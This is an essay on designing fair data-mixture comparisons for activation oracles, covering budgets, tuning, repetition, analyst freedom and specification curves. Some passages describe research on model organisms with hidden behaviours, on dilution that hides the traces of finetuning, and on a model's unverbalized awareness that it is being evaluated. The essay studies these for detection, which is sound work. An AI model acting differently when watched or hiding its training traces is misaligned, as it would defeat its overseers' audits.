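- **Optimiser steps:** how many times training updates the weights. Each step uses one batch of examples.
- **Compute:** how much calculation the run takes, often given in processor hours.
- **Unique data:** how many different examples the model sees.
- **Tuning effort:** how many trial runs the team spends looking for good settings.

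Suppose a team has 100,000 short questions averaging 50 tokens and a second dataset of long questions averaging 150 tokens. One arm trains on short questions only. The other trains on equal numbers of both, so its examples average 100 tokens. Both arms use batches of 20 examples.

| Budget held equal | Arm | Examples | Tokens | Steps | Unique examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Short only | 100,000 | 5 million | 5,000 | 100,000 |
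| Examples | Short and long | 100,000 | 10 million | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens | Short only | 200,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens | Short and long | 100,000 | 10 million | 5,000 | 100,000 |

If both arms train on the same number of examples, the mixed arm gets twice as many tokens. Matching tokens instead makes the short-only arm take twice as many steps and go through its data twice. The team could equalize the steps by giving that arm batches of 40, but then the batch sizes would differ. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that changing the batch size also changes how noisy each update is.

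Even a token count needs a definition, because many training recipes calculate the loss, the quantity that training reduces, on only some of the tokens, such as the answers but not the questions. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), one mixture drew half its tokens from mathematics data, but mathematics made up only 43.58 percent of the tokens that counted towards the loss. Token counts also vary by language. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word in Greek as in English, so a team that replaced an English dataset with its Greek translation at an equal number of tokens would fit only about 40 percent as many examples.

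The compute needed to train an activation oracle also depends on the length of the source text, which the oracle never receives as input. Karvonen and colleagues produced activations during training by running the original model on that text, so an example from a long conversation takes more compute than one from a headline, even if the oracle's question and answer are the same length in both.

The best budget to match depends on who will use the result. Someone renting processors needs to know which mixture is better for the same compute, while someone with a fixed stock of labelled questions needs to know which is better for the same amount of unique data. If the ranking might depend on the budget, it makes sense to report results for both. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) did this for optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights. Muon did better on all four tasks when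 every optimiser had the same amount of data. With equal training time, the winner depended on factors such as the model's size and the number of tokens in a batch.

### Adding a dataset or substituting it

Suppose a mixture contains 60,000 examples from dataset A and 40,000 from dataset B, and a team wants to know whether dataset C would help. If the team adds 100,000 examples from C without changing the rest, the model trains on twice as many examples, so a higher score could come from the content of C or just from longer training.

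The team can instead keep the total at 100,000, but then each example of C replaces an example of A or B. If C takes half the total and the team cuts the other datasets in proportion, 30,000 examples of A and 20,000 of B remain. The change in score then reflects both the benefit of adding C and the harm of removing half the old data.

Let a and c be the number of points that another thousand examples of A or C would add to the score. Adding a thousand examples of C changes the score by c, while substituting them for a thousand examples of A changes it by

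c − a.

If c is 0.2 and a is 0.3, adding the dataset raises the score by 0.2, while substituting it lowers the score by 0.1. Both results are correct. The values of c and a also change with the amount of data, because further examples usually help less once a dataset is large. A substitution therefore tends to look better when it removes data the mixture already had plenty of.

### Three oracles with and without context prediction

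Karvonen and colleagues compared three oracles for Qwen3-8B to separate variety from quantity. Some of the examples are exercises in predicting nearby text, which they call context prediction. The others are supervised, meaning each question comes with a labelled answer.

| Arm | System-prompt questions | Yes/no questions | Context prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 64,000 | 336,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
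| Truncated mixture | 25,600 | 134,400 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| Full mixture | 64,000 | 336,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

The split between the two kinds of question in the truncated mixture is based on the assumption that the researchers cut every dataset in proportion. Even if they did not, context prediction made up 60 percent of that mixture, so the mixture kept only 160,000 of the 400,000 supervised examples. The oracle trained on it still beat the supervised-only oracle on most metrics, and the one trained on the full mixture did best overall. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that both variety and quantity help.

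The truncated mixture's advantage can't come from more examples. It probably can't come from extra steps either, because a single pass in batches of 16 gives both mixtures 25,000 steps. The truncated oracle was also trained without 60 percent of the data that most resembles the classification tests, so the comparison, if anything, put context prediction at a disadvantage on those tests.

The cut could have improved results on the open-ended tests. Yes/no questions made up 84 percent of the supervised-only mixture but only about 34 percent of the truncated one. An oracle trained mostly on one-word answers may be worse at naming a secret word or someone's favourite food. If so, part of the gain would come from removing yes/no questions. Training an oracle on only the remaining 160,000 supervised examples would test this. If it did as well as the oracle trained on the truncated mixture, context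 prediction would have contributed nothing.

The arms also had different amounts of text to learn from. Yes/no answers are about one token long. The context-prediction answers range from 1 to 20 tokens according to the paper's main text, and from 1 to 50 according to its appendix, so they average either 10.5 or 25.5. If answers about system prompts average 20 tokens and the loss counts only answers, the supervised-only oracle learned from about 1.6 million answer tokens, while the truncated mixture provided between 3.2 and 6.8 million. With two to four times as much text, the truncated oracle might have improved even if the extra text had not been especially varied.

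"Variety" is also a broad explanation for the effect of one dataset. Context prediction may help because it differs from the other tasks, or because it is a good task in itself. A team could test this by replacing the same 240,000 supervised examples with another kind of task that also differs from the rest.

The full mixture has the same proportions as the truncated mixture but 2.5 times as many examples. If each run made one pass over its data, the number of steps also rose, from 25,000 to 62,500, and compute rose with it. The comparison is good evidence for training on the larger set, but it doesn't show whether more passes over the truncated mixture's 400,000 examples would have done as well.

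To complete the design, the team would need to train an oracle on a million supervised examples, which would show whether context prediction is still the better choice at that size. That would take another 600,000 labelled questions, or two and a half passes over the ones it had. Context prediction has the practical advantage that any collection of text can supply more examples, which a comparison with equal numbers of examples doesn't take into account. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1,000 to produce 45,000 usable explanations of sparse autoencoder features for another possible dataset, and they cite the cost as one reason for not continuing that work.

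### Fifty million tokens for every oracle

Bauer and colleagues instead fixed the number of tokens, training every oracle on exactly 50 million at a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. A token budget keeps a dataset with long answers from getting extra text, but it lets the number of examples vary. Karvonen and colleagues' million examples averaged about 65 tokens each. At that average, 50 million tokens hold about 770,000 examples, but if a new dataset raised the average to 80, they would hold 625,000.

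Bauer and colleagues also replaced datasets instead of adding them, so their comparisons, including the gain of 0.066 from new questions, estimate c − a. If the old questions encouraged guessing, as Bauer and colleagues suspected, a may be negative, and removing those questions would have raised the score even if nothing had replaced them. The result is still a sound reason to prefer the new questions to the old ones, but an arm with neither set would show how much the new questions contribute.

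Bauer and colleagues' five-layer oracle raises another counting problem. It receives five activations for each position in the source text, and each needs a placeholder in the prompt. With 50 tokens of text and 10 positions, a one-layer prompt has 60 tokens and a five-layer prompt has 100. If the placeholders count towards the 50 million, the five-layer oracle was trained on far fewer examples, which makes its gain more impressive. If they don't, it used more compute, and the paper warns that feeding in several layers can lengthen training.

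They also acknowledge that 50 million tokens left their oracles slightly undertrained compared with the original recipe, though they say the ranking of recipes was already stable. The stability of the ranking is worth checking in any short comparison, because a mixture that produces faster gains early in training may not stay ahead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that rankings of optimisers often changed during training.

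### When one dataset runs out

A team that matches the number of examples or tokens in two mixtures may have to repeat a small dataset to fill its share. Two studies of fine-tuning suggest that this repetition itself affects the results, although they point in different directions.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B on worked reasoning and held the number of updates fixed. Training on fewer examples for more passes gave better scores on difficult mathematics and science questions. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends fresh examples over more passes. In all 12 of its comparisons with larger datasets, models trained for four passes predicted held-out text less well than the better of those trained for one or two passes.

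The results may be compatible, because the second study let the number of updates grow with each pass and measured how well the model predicted text instead of whether it solved problems. But a team that repeats data in only one arm can't assume the repetition is harmless, or even know which arm it favours.

Small pilots can also mislead because they repeat data less than the full run does. Suppose a dataset of 50,000 examples has to fill half of a million-example mixture. The full run will go through the dataset ten times, but a pilot a tenth as long will go through it once, so the pilot won't show the effects of heavy repetition. The team can correct this by giving the pilot only 5,000 of the 50,000 examples. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) tested pilots that control for repetition. For a model with 757 million parameters, two such pilots used about 19 percent of the target number of tokens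 and identified the best mixture in the sweep.

### A random subset of the same size

The best part of a dataset is usually smaller than the whole, so comparing the two mixes the effect of quality with the effect of size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos avoided this when they tested whether to select Greek reasoning examples by structure. They scored the examples for structure and compared the 15,607 highest-scoring ones with 15,607 drawn at random from the same pool. The score gave a weight of 0.40 to signs that the writer had changed course, 0.25 to checking the work, 0.25 to flowing prose and 0.10 to length.

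| First-phase training data | Examples | Mean structure score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by structure | 15,607 | 0.836 | 69.5 |
| Random | 15,607 | 0.587 | 69.0 |
| Whole pool | 62,562 | not given | 69.5 |

The random subset scored almost as well as the selected one, which leaves little reason to credit the selection. Without the random subset, a reader might have concluded that selection was working very well, since the selected quarter of the data matched the score of the whole pool.

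The two subsets have the same number of examples and, with batches of 32, the same number of training steps, about 490. They probably differ in tokens, because the structure score favours longer reasoning. Less is held equal in the comparison with the whole pool, which has four times as many unique examples. Because the model went through the data once, training on the pool also took more steps, about 1,960.

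Kirouane and Petrocheilos title this part of their paper "Data selection does nothing", which is too strong a claim for one run per arm. If these runs vary as much as the three reseeded ones, the 95 percent interval around the half-point difference extends about 12 points either way. The control rules out size as an explanation, but selection could still produce a useful gain that is too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

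### Giving both mixtures a fair learning rate

Two mixtures can have the same amount of data by every measure and still differ in how well their training settings suit them. Karvonen and colleagues tried six learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0003 on Gemma-2-9B, with both the full mixture and the system-prompt questions alone. The full mixture's scores stayed fairly stable except at the highest rate, while scores from the system-prompt questions alone varied much more. On the test of identifying the user's gender, training on those questions alone reached 91 percent at its best rate and 65 percent at its second best.

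The full mixture scored 97 percent on this test. It leads the narrow mixture by 6 points when the narrow mixture uses its best rate and by 32 points when the narrow mixture uses its second-best rate. A team that tuned only the full mixture could easily have reported the 32-point lead.

The learning rate may not explain the whole 26-point drop. With one run at each rate, the drop would also include random variation from two seeds, and part of it could come from a shift in the oracle's default answer.

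Karvonen and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.00001 for all their later experiments with open models, so every arm had the same rate, but the rate wasn't tuned equally for each. The 400,000-example comparison used Qwen3-8B, and its supervised-only arm combined system-prompt and yes/no questions. The learning-rate sweep covered neither that model nor that combination. If narrower mixtures are generally more sensitive to the rate, the shared rate was most likely to hurt the supervised-only arm.

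*Survey of Optimizers* distinguishes three ways to compare training methods, and they also apply to mixtures. A team can compare the best result each achieves after a similar search over settings, the results with settings carried over from elsewhere, or the range of settings over which each works well. On the gender test, the full mixture has a small advantage in best result and a large one in the range of settings that work well. The range may matter more to someone who can do only one run.

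*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) argues for choosing the dataset that performs best under its own tuned training settings, since a team will tune the final model anyway. In tests with a small version of GPT-2, a slight change in learning rate could reverse which dataset looked better, even though both rates were close to optimal.

This standard can make a large difference to published claims. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* tuned 11 optimisers fairly and found that most of the claimed advantages over AdamW, the usual choice, disappeared. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

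*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gave every optimiser the same number of tuning trials on each task, either 50 or 100, at a fifth of the full training length. It then ran the best settings at full length with three different seeds and reported scores only from those runs, which kept the scores of lucky trials out of the results.

A smaller version would be feasible for oracles. A full run on Qwen3-8B takes 10 hours, so testing six learning rates for each of two mixtures at a fifth of the length would take 24 hours. Three full runs of each mixture at its best rate would take another 60. The main risk is that the best rate for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

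Tuning for one test can also hurt another. Karvonen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate for Claude Haiku 3.5 sometimes moved scores on yes/no and open-ended questions in opposite directions. They attribute Claude's fairly low classification scores to their chosen learning rate, which was not the best one for classification. Two teams could give both mixtures the same number of trials and still reach different conclusions because they tuned for different tests.

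### Matching what the models do

Researchers can also match the trained models and let the budgets differ. Szablewski and colleagues wanted to know whether some ways of building a model organism make its hidden behaviour easier to detect. The behaviour may be easier to detect simply because a model shows it more often, so they adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until all the versions showed it about equally often. On the final test, nearly all the versions had rates within 6 points of the reference version's. Each rate had a standard error of about 2 points, so the match could hardly have been much closer.

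This match required very different budgets. The version trained only on documents containing false facts about cakes needed 960 examples, while the reference version was trained on 378,301. The reference version learned the facts during the model's ordinary training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only about 2.4 percent of its examples concerned cakes, but that is still about 9,000, more than nine times the 960 in the smaller set.

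Szablewski and colleagues found that, when behaviour was matched, diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated material had no consistent effect on the accuracy of activation oracles. Accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that diluting the training data with ordinary web text made hidden training much harder to detect. They kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 web samples. Even 4,000 samples considerably reduced the traces of training. But the models also tended to learn the false facts less well. This was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the level of an untrained model after the smallest addition.

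Minder and colleagues measured what happens when a researcher adds unrelated data to a fixed set, including any loss of the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues asked whether dilution still makes a model harder to read when the behaviour is equally strong. Someone building a realistic test for interpretability tools would want the second study's answer, since a model that no longer has the behaviour is useless as a test.

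But matching the models' behaviour does not isolate the effect of dilution, because the researchers had to change other parts of the training to restore that behaviour. In one pair of cake models trained on preferred and rejected answers, the diluted model saw 13,504 examples and the undiluted one 2,688. Half of the diluted set was unrelated to cake, so that model still saw 2.5 times as many cake examples. In the corresponding pair trained to favour Italian food, the diluted model saw 256 examples at a learning rate of 0.000025, while the undiluted one saw 2,560 at a tenth of that rate. Any difference in how readable the models are could therefore come from the dilution, the number of relevant examples or the learning rate.

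Two models that behave equally on one test can still differ in other ways. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that small differences remained in how often the behaviour appeared where it shouldn't and in how easily a reader could guess it from ordinary output. They suggest training each family at several matched strengths to show how much the strength of the behaviour matters.

A team comparing oracle mixtures could do the same by training the oracles until they answer held-out examples of a shared training task equally well, then testing them on unfamiliar tasks such as PersonaQA. The result would show which mixture generalises better from the same level of skill, but not which gives the better oracle for 10 hours of training, because one mixture might need 5 hours to reach that level and the other 50.

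## How the choice of conditions can produce a result

Two teams could train oracles on the same two mixtures, with the same budgets, and still reach opposite conclusions, because each team must choose which layer to read, what to ask the oracle, how to score its answers and which results to publish. These choices are part of the analyst's freedom, meaning the conditions, metrics and comparisons that a researcher could reasonably have chosen differently.

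A careful researcher can reach a false conclusion if the results influenced the choice of conditions. This can happen even if the researcher didn't invent or alter data, or deliberately try many analyses and report the one that worked.

### A song that made students younger

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used real data and a standard test to support the impossible claim that listening to a song made people younger. Students listened either to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. The Beatles group was almost a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040).

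The first version of their report mentioned only 20 of the 34 students who took part and two of the three songs used. The researchers had recorded ten other measures and had checked the results after about every ten participants. The effect depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who compares groups of 20 at the usual 5 percent significance level when no real difference exists. The last column gives a rough counterpart for mixture ablations.

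| Choice left open | False positives | Counterpart in an ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Test either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Two benchmarks, or their average |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More seeds if the first few show no clear gap |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that depends on it | 11.7% | Adjust for answer length, or look for a gain on one type of question |
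| Run three conditions and report any pair or the trend | 12.6% | Train three mixtures and report any pair or the trend |
| All four | 60.7% | |

If the four choices acted separately, they would produce a false positive in about 36 percent of experiments. The actual rate is much higher because the researcher can combine the choices, testing each outcome with each adjustment, for each pair of conditions, before and after adding participants.

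The 61 percent applies to someone who uses all four freedoms to look for an effect that doesn't exist, so it isn't an estimate of how many published findings are false. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that many articles nevertheless cited the simulations as a sign that false positives are common.

Checking for significance more often during data collection raises the false-positive rate. In one simulation, a researcher started with 10 participants per group and tested again after each new one, stopping at significance or at 50 per group. This produced a false effect 22 percent of the time. A team can make the same mistake with seeds. If it trains three runs per arm and adds three more only when the gap isn't significant, its false-positive rate rises from 5 to about 8 percent, even if it knows the standard deviation between runs.

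In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping outcomes, conditions or participants to reach statistical significance. People thought this was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations convinced the three of them that it was more like robbing a bank.

### The same problem with a single analysis

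A researcher who ran only one test may feel safe from all this. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this is a mistake. Write y for the data, φ for the choices made in analysing them, and T for the resulting test. They distinguish:

- **T(y; φ)**: the researcher fixes the choices in advance and runs one test.
- **T(y; φ(y))**: the researcher runs one test, but would have made different choices if the data had come out differently.
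- **T(y; φ_best(y))**: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think that most of the trouble comes from φ(y), while researchers who hear the criticism believe they stand accused of φ_best(y).

Suppose a team compares two equally good data mixtures on open-ended and yes/no questions, sees on the chart that the gap is clearer for open-ended questions, and tests only that gap. The team can explain a gain there because varied data should help with unfamiliar tasks, but it could also have explained a gain on yes/no questions, and would have tested that gap instead if it had been clearer. If the two gaps are independent, this choice raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 1 − 0.95², or just under 10 percent, the same as if the team had run both tests and reported the better result.

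Their real examples include two papers on the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. The first compared days 6–14 with all other days and reported an effect on the colour of women's clothes across the whole sample. The second compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported opposite effects on voting in single and married women. All these choices were defensible, and neither team had registered them in advance.

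Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value is a statement about data that never occurred, and calculating it requires knowing what the researcher would have done with those data. They concede that the problem is minor when real differences are large and measurements are precise, so it matters far more for a gain of two points than for one of thirty.

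Terms such as "fishing" and "p-hacking" can hide the problem by suggesting misconduct. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, warns that a focus on misconduct makes honest researchers assume their methods are fine because they haven't cheated.

### How far one choice can move an oracle's score

In a mixture ablation, the team chooses the mixtures, the baseline and the base model. It also chooses the layer and token positions that supply the activations, the wording of the question, the metric, when to stop, and which arms to report. Bauer and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues, and Jo (2026) in *Committed Before Reasoning* report how much some of these choices matter. In each row of the table, the oracle's weights stay the same.

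| Choice | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Detecting sycophancy (flattering the user) | 0.50 by accuracy, 0.83 by AUROC |
| Number of tokens read | Explaining why a model is about to revise its reasoning | 1.26 out of 5 from the last token, 2.10 from the last 50 |
| Question wording | Reading a recommendation the model has just made | 2, 7 or 11 correct out of 16 |
| Token position | Taboo, after training on system-prompt questions only | 4.4% from the full sequence, 21.6% from one token |
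| Handling of unsure answers | Taboo | 46.6% of all items, or 94.3% of the items kept |

The choice of metric can change how well an oracle appears to perform. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles often answer "no" whatever the question, so they score about 50% on a balanced test. But these oracles still assign relatively more probability to "yes" when the right answer is yes, and AUROC detects this. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that released oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks, including sycophancy detection. Bauer and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result largely to the habit of answering "no". That habit can't explain the failure in arithmetic, where the oracle produced the same few numbers for every problem.

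A mixture with more yes/no questions might correct this tendency and raise accuracy by 20 points without changing AUROC. The gain would help someone who reads the oracle's answers directly, but it wouldn't show that the oracle had learned to extract more information from the activations.

In Bauer and colleagues' reasoning task, whether the oracle beat Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text depended on how many tokens the oracle read. It lost when it read only the last token, drew level at about 20 tokens and won at 50. They advise trying several window sizes before comparing an oracle with a text-only baseline. That is sensible, but trying five window sizes for the oracle and only one prompt for the baseline gives the oracle more chances to win.

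Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model usually recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo gave an oracle the activations from 16 such replies, including the recommendation itself. The oracle was right twice when asked what answer the model was going to give, and 11 times when the question was reworded to ask whether the model would say walk or drive.

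Jo suspects that the closed question was closer to the oracle's training data. If so, a question's wording can favour one training mixture over another, as may have happened with PersonaQA. On open-ended questions, all of Karvonen and colleagues' training mixtures for Claude Haiku 3.5 performed within error of one another. On a yes/no version, the full-mixture oracles clearly beat those trained only on system-prompt questions, for all four base models. Depending on which version it used, a team could have reported that the mixture made no difference for Claude or that it made a clear one.

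Karvonen and colleagues say they used the full sequence for all three secret-keeping tests, for simplicity and consistency, but their appendix reports that a single token, the one that opens the assistant's turn, worked best for Taboo. The full mixture's headline score on Taboo was 21 percent. If the narrow oracle's scores also come from Gemma, the full mixture led it by about 17 points when both read the full sequence, but the two would have tied if only the narrow oracle had read the single token. The full mixture also did noticeably better with the single token, so it might still lead if both read that token. Karvonen and colleagues note that an auditor who doesn't know the right answers may be unable to tune the token position.

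A tool's reported accuracy can depend on how unsure answers are treated. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times per item and kept only the items on which at least eight answers agreed. This left 19.4 percent of the items. The oracle was correct on 94.3 percent of those, or about 18 percent of the full set. All three figures accurately describe the same tool. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) avoids choosing among them by showing accuracy at every level of confidence.

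That paper also shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing a layer. For three of its four oracles, it uses whichever of three depths gave the highest task accuracy. For Gemma-2-9B, that depth was 25 percent of the way through the model, while Karvonen and colleagues took the same oracle's input from 50 percent.

Jo first limited Qwen's replies to 1,024 tokens. With extended reasoning on, the model recommended walking, the wrong answer, in 45 to 95 percent of replies, depending on the system prompt, which suggested that reasoning helped. But the limit had cut off 31 of the 35 replies that contained no recommendation. With 4,096 tokens, the range was 85 to 100 percent and the apparent benefit disappeared. Jo found the error by reading the replies, which is a good way to catch choices that researchers made without noticing.

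*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations mention the word linked to that model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 40 percent of the descriptions for models linked to other words mentioned "book". A test with only a few words would look much easier if one of them were "book".

**Which arms to report.** Karvonen and colleagues also tried training on sparse autoencoder features, but the results were mixed and they left that data out of the final mixture. They describe the attempt in an appendix, and Bauer and colleagues do the same for their unsuccessful attempts at reinforcement learning. Many papers omit such attempts. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed published social science and found 36 cases in which a fine-tuned language model failed completely. It says researchers rarely document such failures.

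### What the best arm gains from being the best

Selection inflates a score even when every arm is equally good. Suppose two runs of equal recipes score X and Y, with standard deviation σ. The higher score is

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The first term is correct on average. For scores that follow a bell curve, the average of |X − Y| is 2σ/√π, so the second term adds σ/√π, or 0.56σ. With more arms, the bonus grows:

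| Equal arms | Expected lead of the best over the true mean | Greek models, one run per arm | Greek models, three runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 3.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 5.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 6.8 points | 3.9 points |

The last two columns use the standard deviation of 4.4 points from the Greek reasoning models. Running every arm with three seeds only divides the bonus by √3, so a team that does this can still report a sizeable gain when there is no real effect.

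If a team trains ten new mixtures and one baseline, and all eleven are equally good, the baseline has a 1 in 11 chance of coming first, so the team will find an "improvement" 91 percent of the time. The choice of baseline can inflate the gap further. The expected gap between the best and worst of ten equally good conditions is 3.1σ, or 13.5 points for the Greek models.

Choosing among tests has a similar effect. With twelve independent tests at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false positive is

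1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46.

Karvonen and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by reporting all twelve of their combinations of model and test, but a reader who quotes only the most impressive curve reintroduces it. The probability would also be somewhat below 46 percent in their case, because many of their tests share an oracle.

A standard correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.004. Simmons and colleagues reject this as a general remedy for analysts' freedom to choose among analyses, because nobody can count the analyses a researcher would have been willing to run. The correction works well for a fixed list of benchmarks, but it can't account for another layer the team would have tried if the first results had been disappointing.

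### What a validation split protects against

For each secret-keeping test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two oracle prompts and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Suppose both prompts have a true accuracy of 50 percent and the team tries each on 100 validation questions. Each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the higher of the two scores will average 52.8 percent. The chosen prompt will average 50 percent on new test questions, so reporting its score on those questions removes the upward bias from picking the higher score.

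A validation split doesn't control for luck in the training run, because the same checkpoint answers both sets of questions. If both sets also use the same 20 Taboo models, the split can't show whether a prompt would work on other models with other secrets.

When a team compares mixtures, the oracle it uses to pick the prompt can affect the result. A prompt that suits the full-mixture oracle may suit the others less well. It is fairer to use the best prompt for each oracle, provided that the team tries the same number of prompts on each.

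The split also protects only the choices the team makes with it. Karvonen and colleagues describe using validation data for the prompts, but not for their findings about which token positions worked best. If a team looks at its test scores, changes the layer and tests again, it is using the test set as a second validation set. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that reusing the same data can lead to overfitting even when each step looks sound.

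Any bias in Karvonen and colleagues' results is probably small, because there were only two prompts. They took stronger precautions elsewhere. They used one open-ended prompt, which they did not revise, for the test in which an agent investigates a fine-tuned model. They also chose Claude's learning rate partly on unfamiliar tasks that are not in their reported results.

### Reporting all the reasonable analyses

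A researcher can report the results of many sets of choices instead of defending one. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) note that the same raw data can produce many data sets, depending on how a researcher excludes, transforms and codes the data. A multiverse analysis repeats the test on every reasonable data set. The researchers apply this to the effect of fertility on religiosity and political attitudes, the subject of one of the papers that Gelman and Loken criticise, and show that relying on a single data set can mislead.

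In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) propose a closely related method. The researcher lists the justified and non-redundant ways of doing the analysis, called specifications, and plots their results in order of size. A grid below the plot shows which choices produced each result. The researcher then uses a statistical test to check whether the whole set of results would be surprising if there were no effect.

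Bertran and colleagues drew such curves from nearly 5,000 analyses by AI agents. Agents working on the same data set received the same hypothesis and quantity to estimate. For one data set, on television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. Human analysts also disagree. When 29 teams studied whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence and nine did not.

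Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set, between agents told it was implausible and agents encouraged to search for support. The instructions still shifted the results after an auditing model filtered out invalid analyses. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect than encouraging agents to search for support, and such a search now takes little effort.

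A specification curve for a mixture ablation could start with four oracles trained on a narrow mixture and four on a broad one. The team wants to know whether the broad mixture makes an oracle better at detecting sycophancy. It considers three layers, two window sizes, three wordings and two metrics, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. For each one, it subtracts the narrow arm's mean score from the broad arm's. Five of the 36 results might look like this:

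| Position in the curve | Gap | Layer depth | Tokens read | Wording | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.02 | 75% | 20 | B | AUROC |
| 10th | 0.02 | 25% | 50 | A | AUROC |
| 19th | 0.04 | 50% | 20 | C | AUROC |
| 28th | 0.09 | 50% | 50 | B | Accuracy |
| 36th | 0.15 | 25% | 20 | A | Accuracy |

A paper that reported only the last row would be correct but misleading. In this invented example, all the large gaps are in accuracy, which suggests that the broad mixture mostly changed the oracle's tendency to answer "yes".

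The 36 gaps all come from the same eight oracles, so they are not independent. To test the curve as a whole, the team can shuffle the mixture labels among the oracles and recalculate the median gap each time. With four oracles per mixture, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. With one oracle per mixture, the curve could still show how much the gap depends on the evaluation, but it would contain no information about training variance.

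None of this requires extra training, since the team can question the same oracles in more ways. Testing choices about training takes much more computing. Training eight oracles for Qwen3-8B takes about 80 processor hours, so repeating the comparison for each combination of two learning rates and two batch sizes would take 32 oracles and about 320 hours.

A team can also vary just a few choices. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers read three layers, asked with and without an instruction to answer in one word, and put the two options in both orders, which made twelve versions of the question. Averaging over the two orders reduces the effect of any preference for the last option.

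The main difficulty is deciding which specifications to include. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask what it means for options to be arbitrary rather than for one to be better justified. *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, a teaching text, advises including only reasonable specifications that test the same question.

Many options for oracles fail that standard. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an oracle pipeline that reads the first eleven tokens of a prompt by default. On Qwen2.5, those tokens always belong to the same fixed system prompt, so the oracle would describe the same boilerplate every time. Adding that position to the curve would pull the gap between mixtures towards zero even if the mixtures differed. Accuracy and AUROC are both reasonable metrics, but they measure different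 things, so the invented example would be clearer as two curves of 18 specifications each, one per metric. Researchers could also slant a curve by choosing its specifications, but readers can see the list and object to it.

### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Researchers may object that exploratory work needs the freedom to choose the layer, question and metric after seeing results. Nobody knew in advance which layer or question would suit an activation oracle, and a team that had committed to accuracy as its metric might have discarded an oracle with an AUROC of 0.83.

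The critics largely accept exploratory research. Gelman and Loken write that they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time, and that preregistration (fixing the plan before seeing the data) hardly seems possible for most of their projects. Simmons and colleagues also encourage exploration, but they ask researchers either to disclose all the conditions and measures they tried or to repeat the successful analysis exactly on new data.

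Gelman and Loken recommend following an open-ended study with a second one under a fixed plan. They cite a psychology team that had found a large, significant effect and calculated that a repeat had a better than 99 percent chance of success. The repeat found no significant effect (p = 0.59). The team had based its calculation on the first estimate, which was probably inflated.

A team that trains models can collect new data more easily than many psychologists can, because it can train more models. With 20 runs, a team could try ten mixtures once each, fix every choice, and then train the winner and the baseline five more times each. Only the ten new runs would count towards the claim. These would give the team an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about two standard deviations. The team might miss a smaller gain, but selecting the winner would no longer inflate the estimate.

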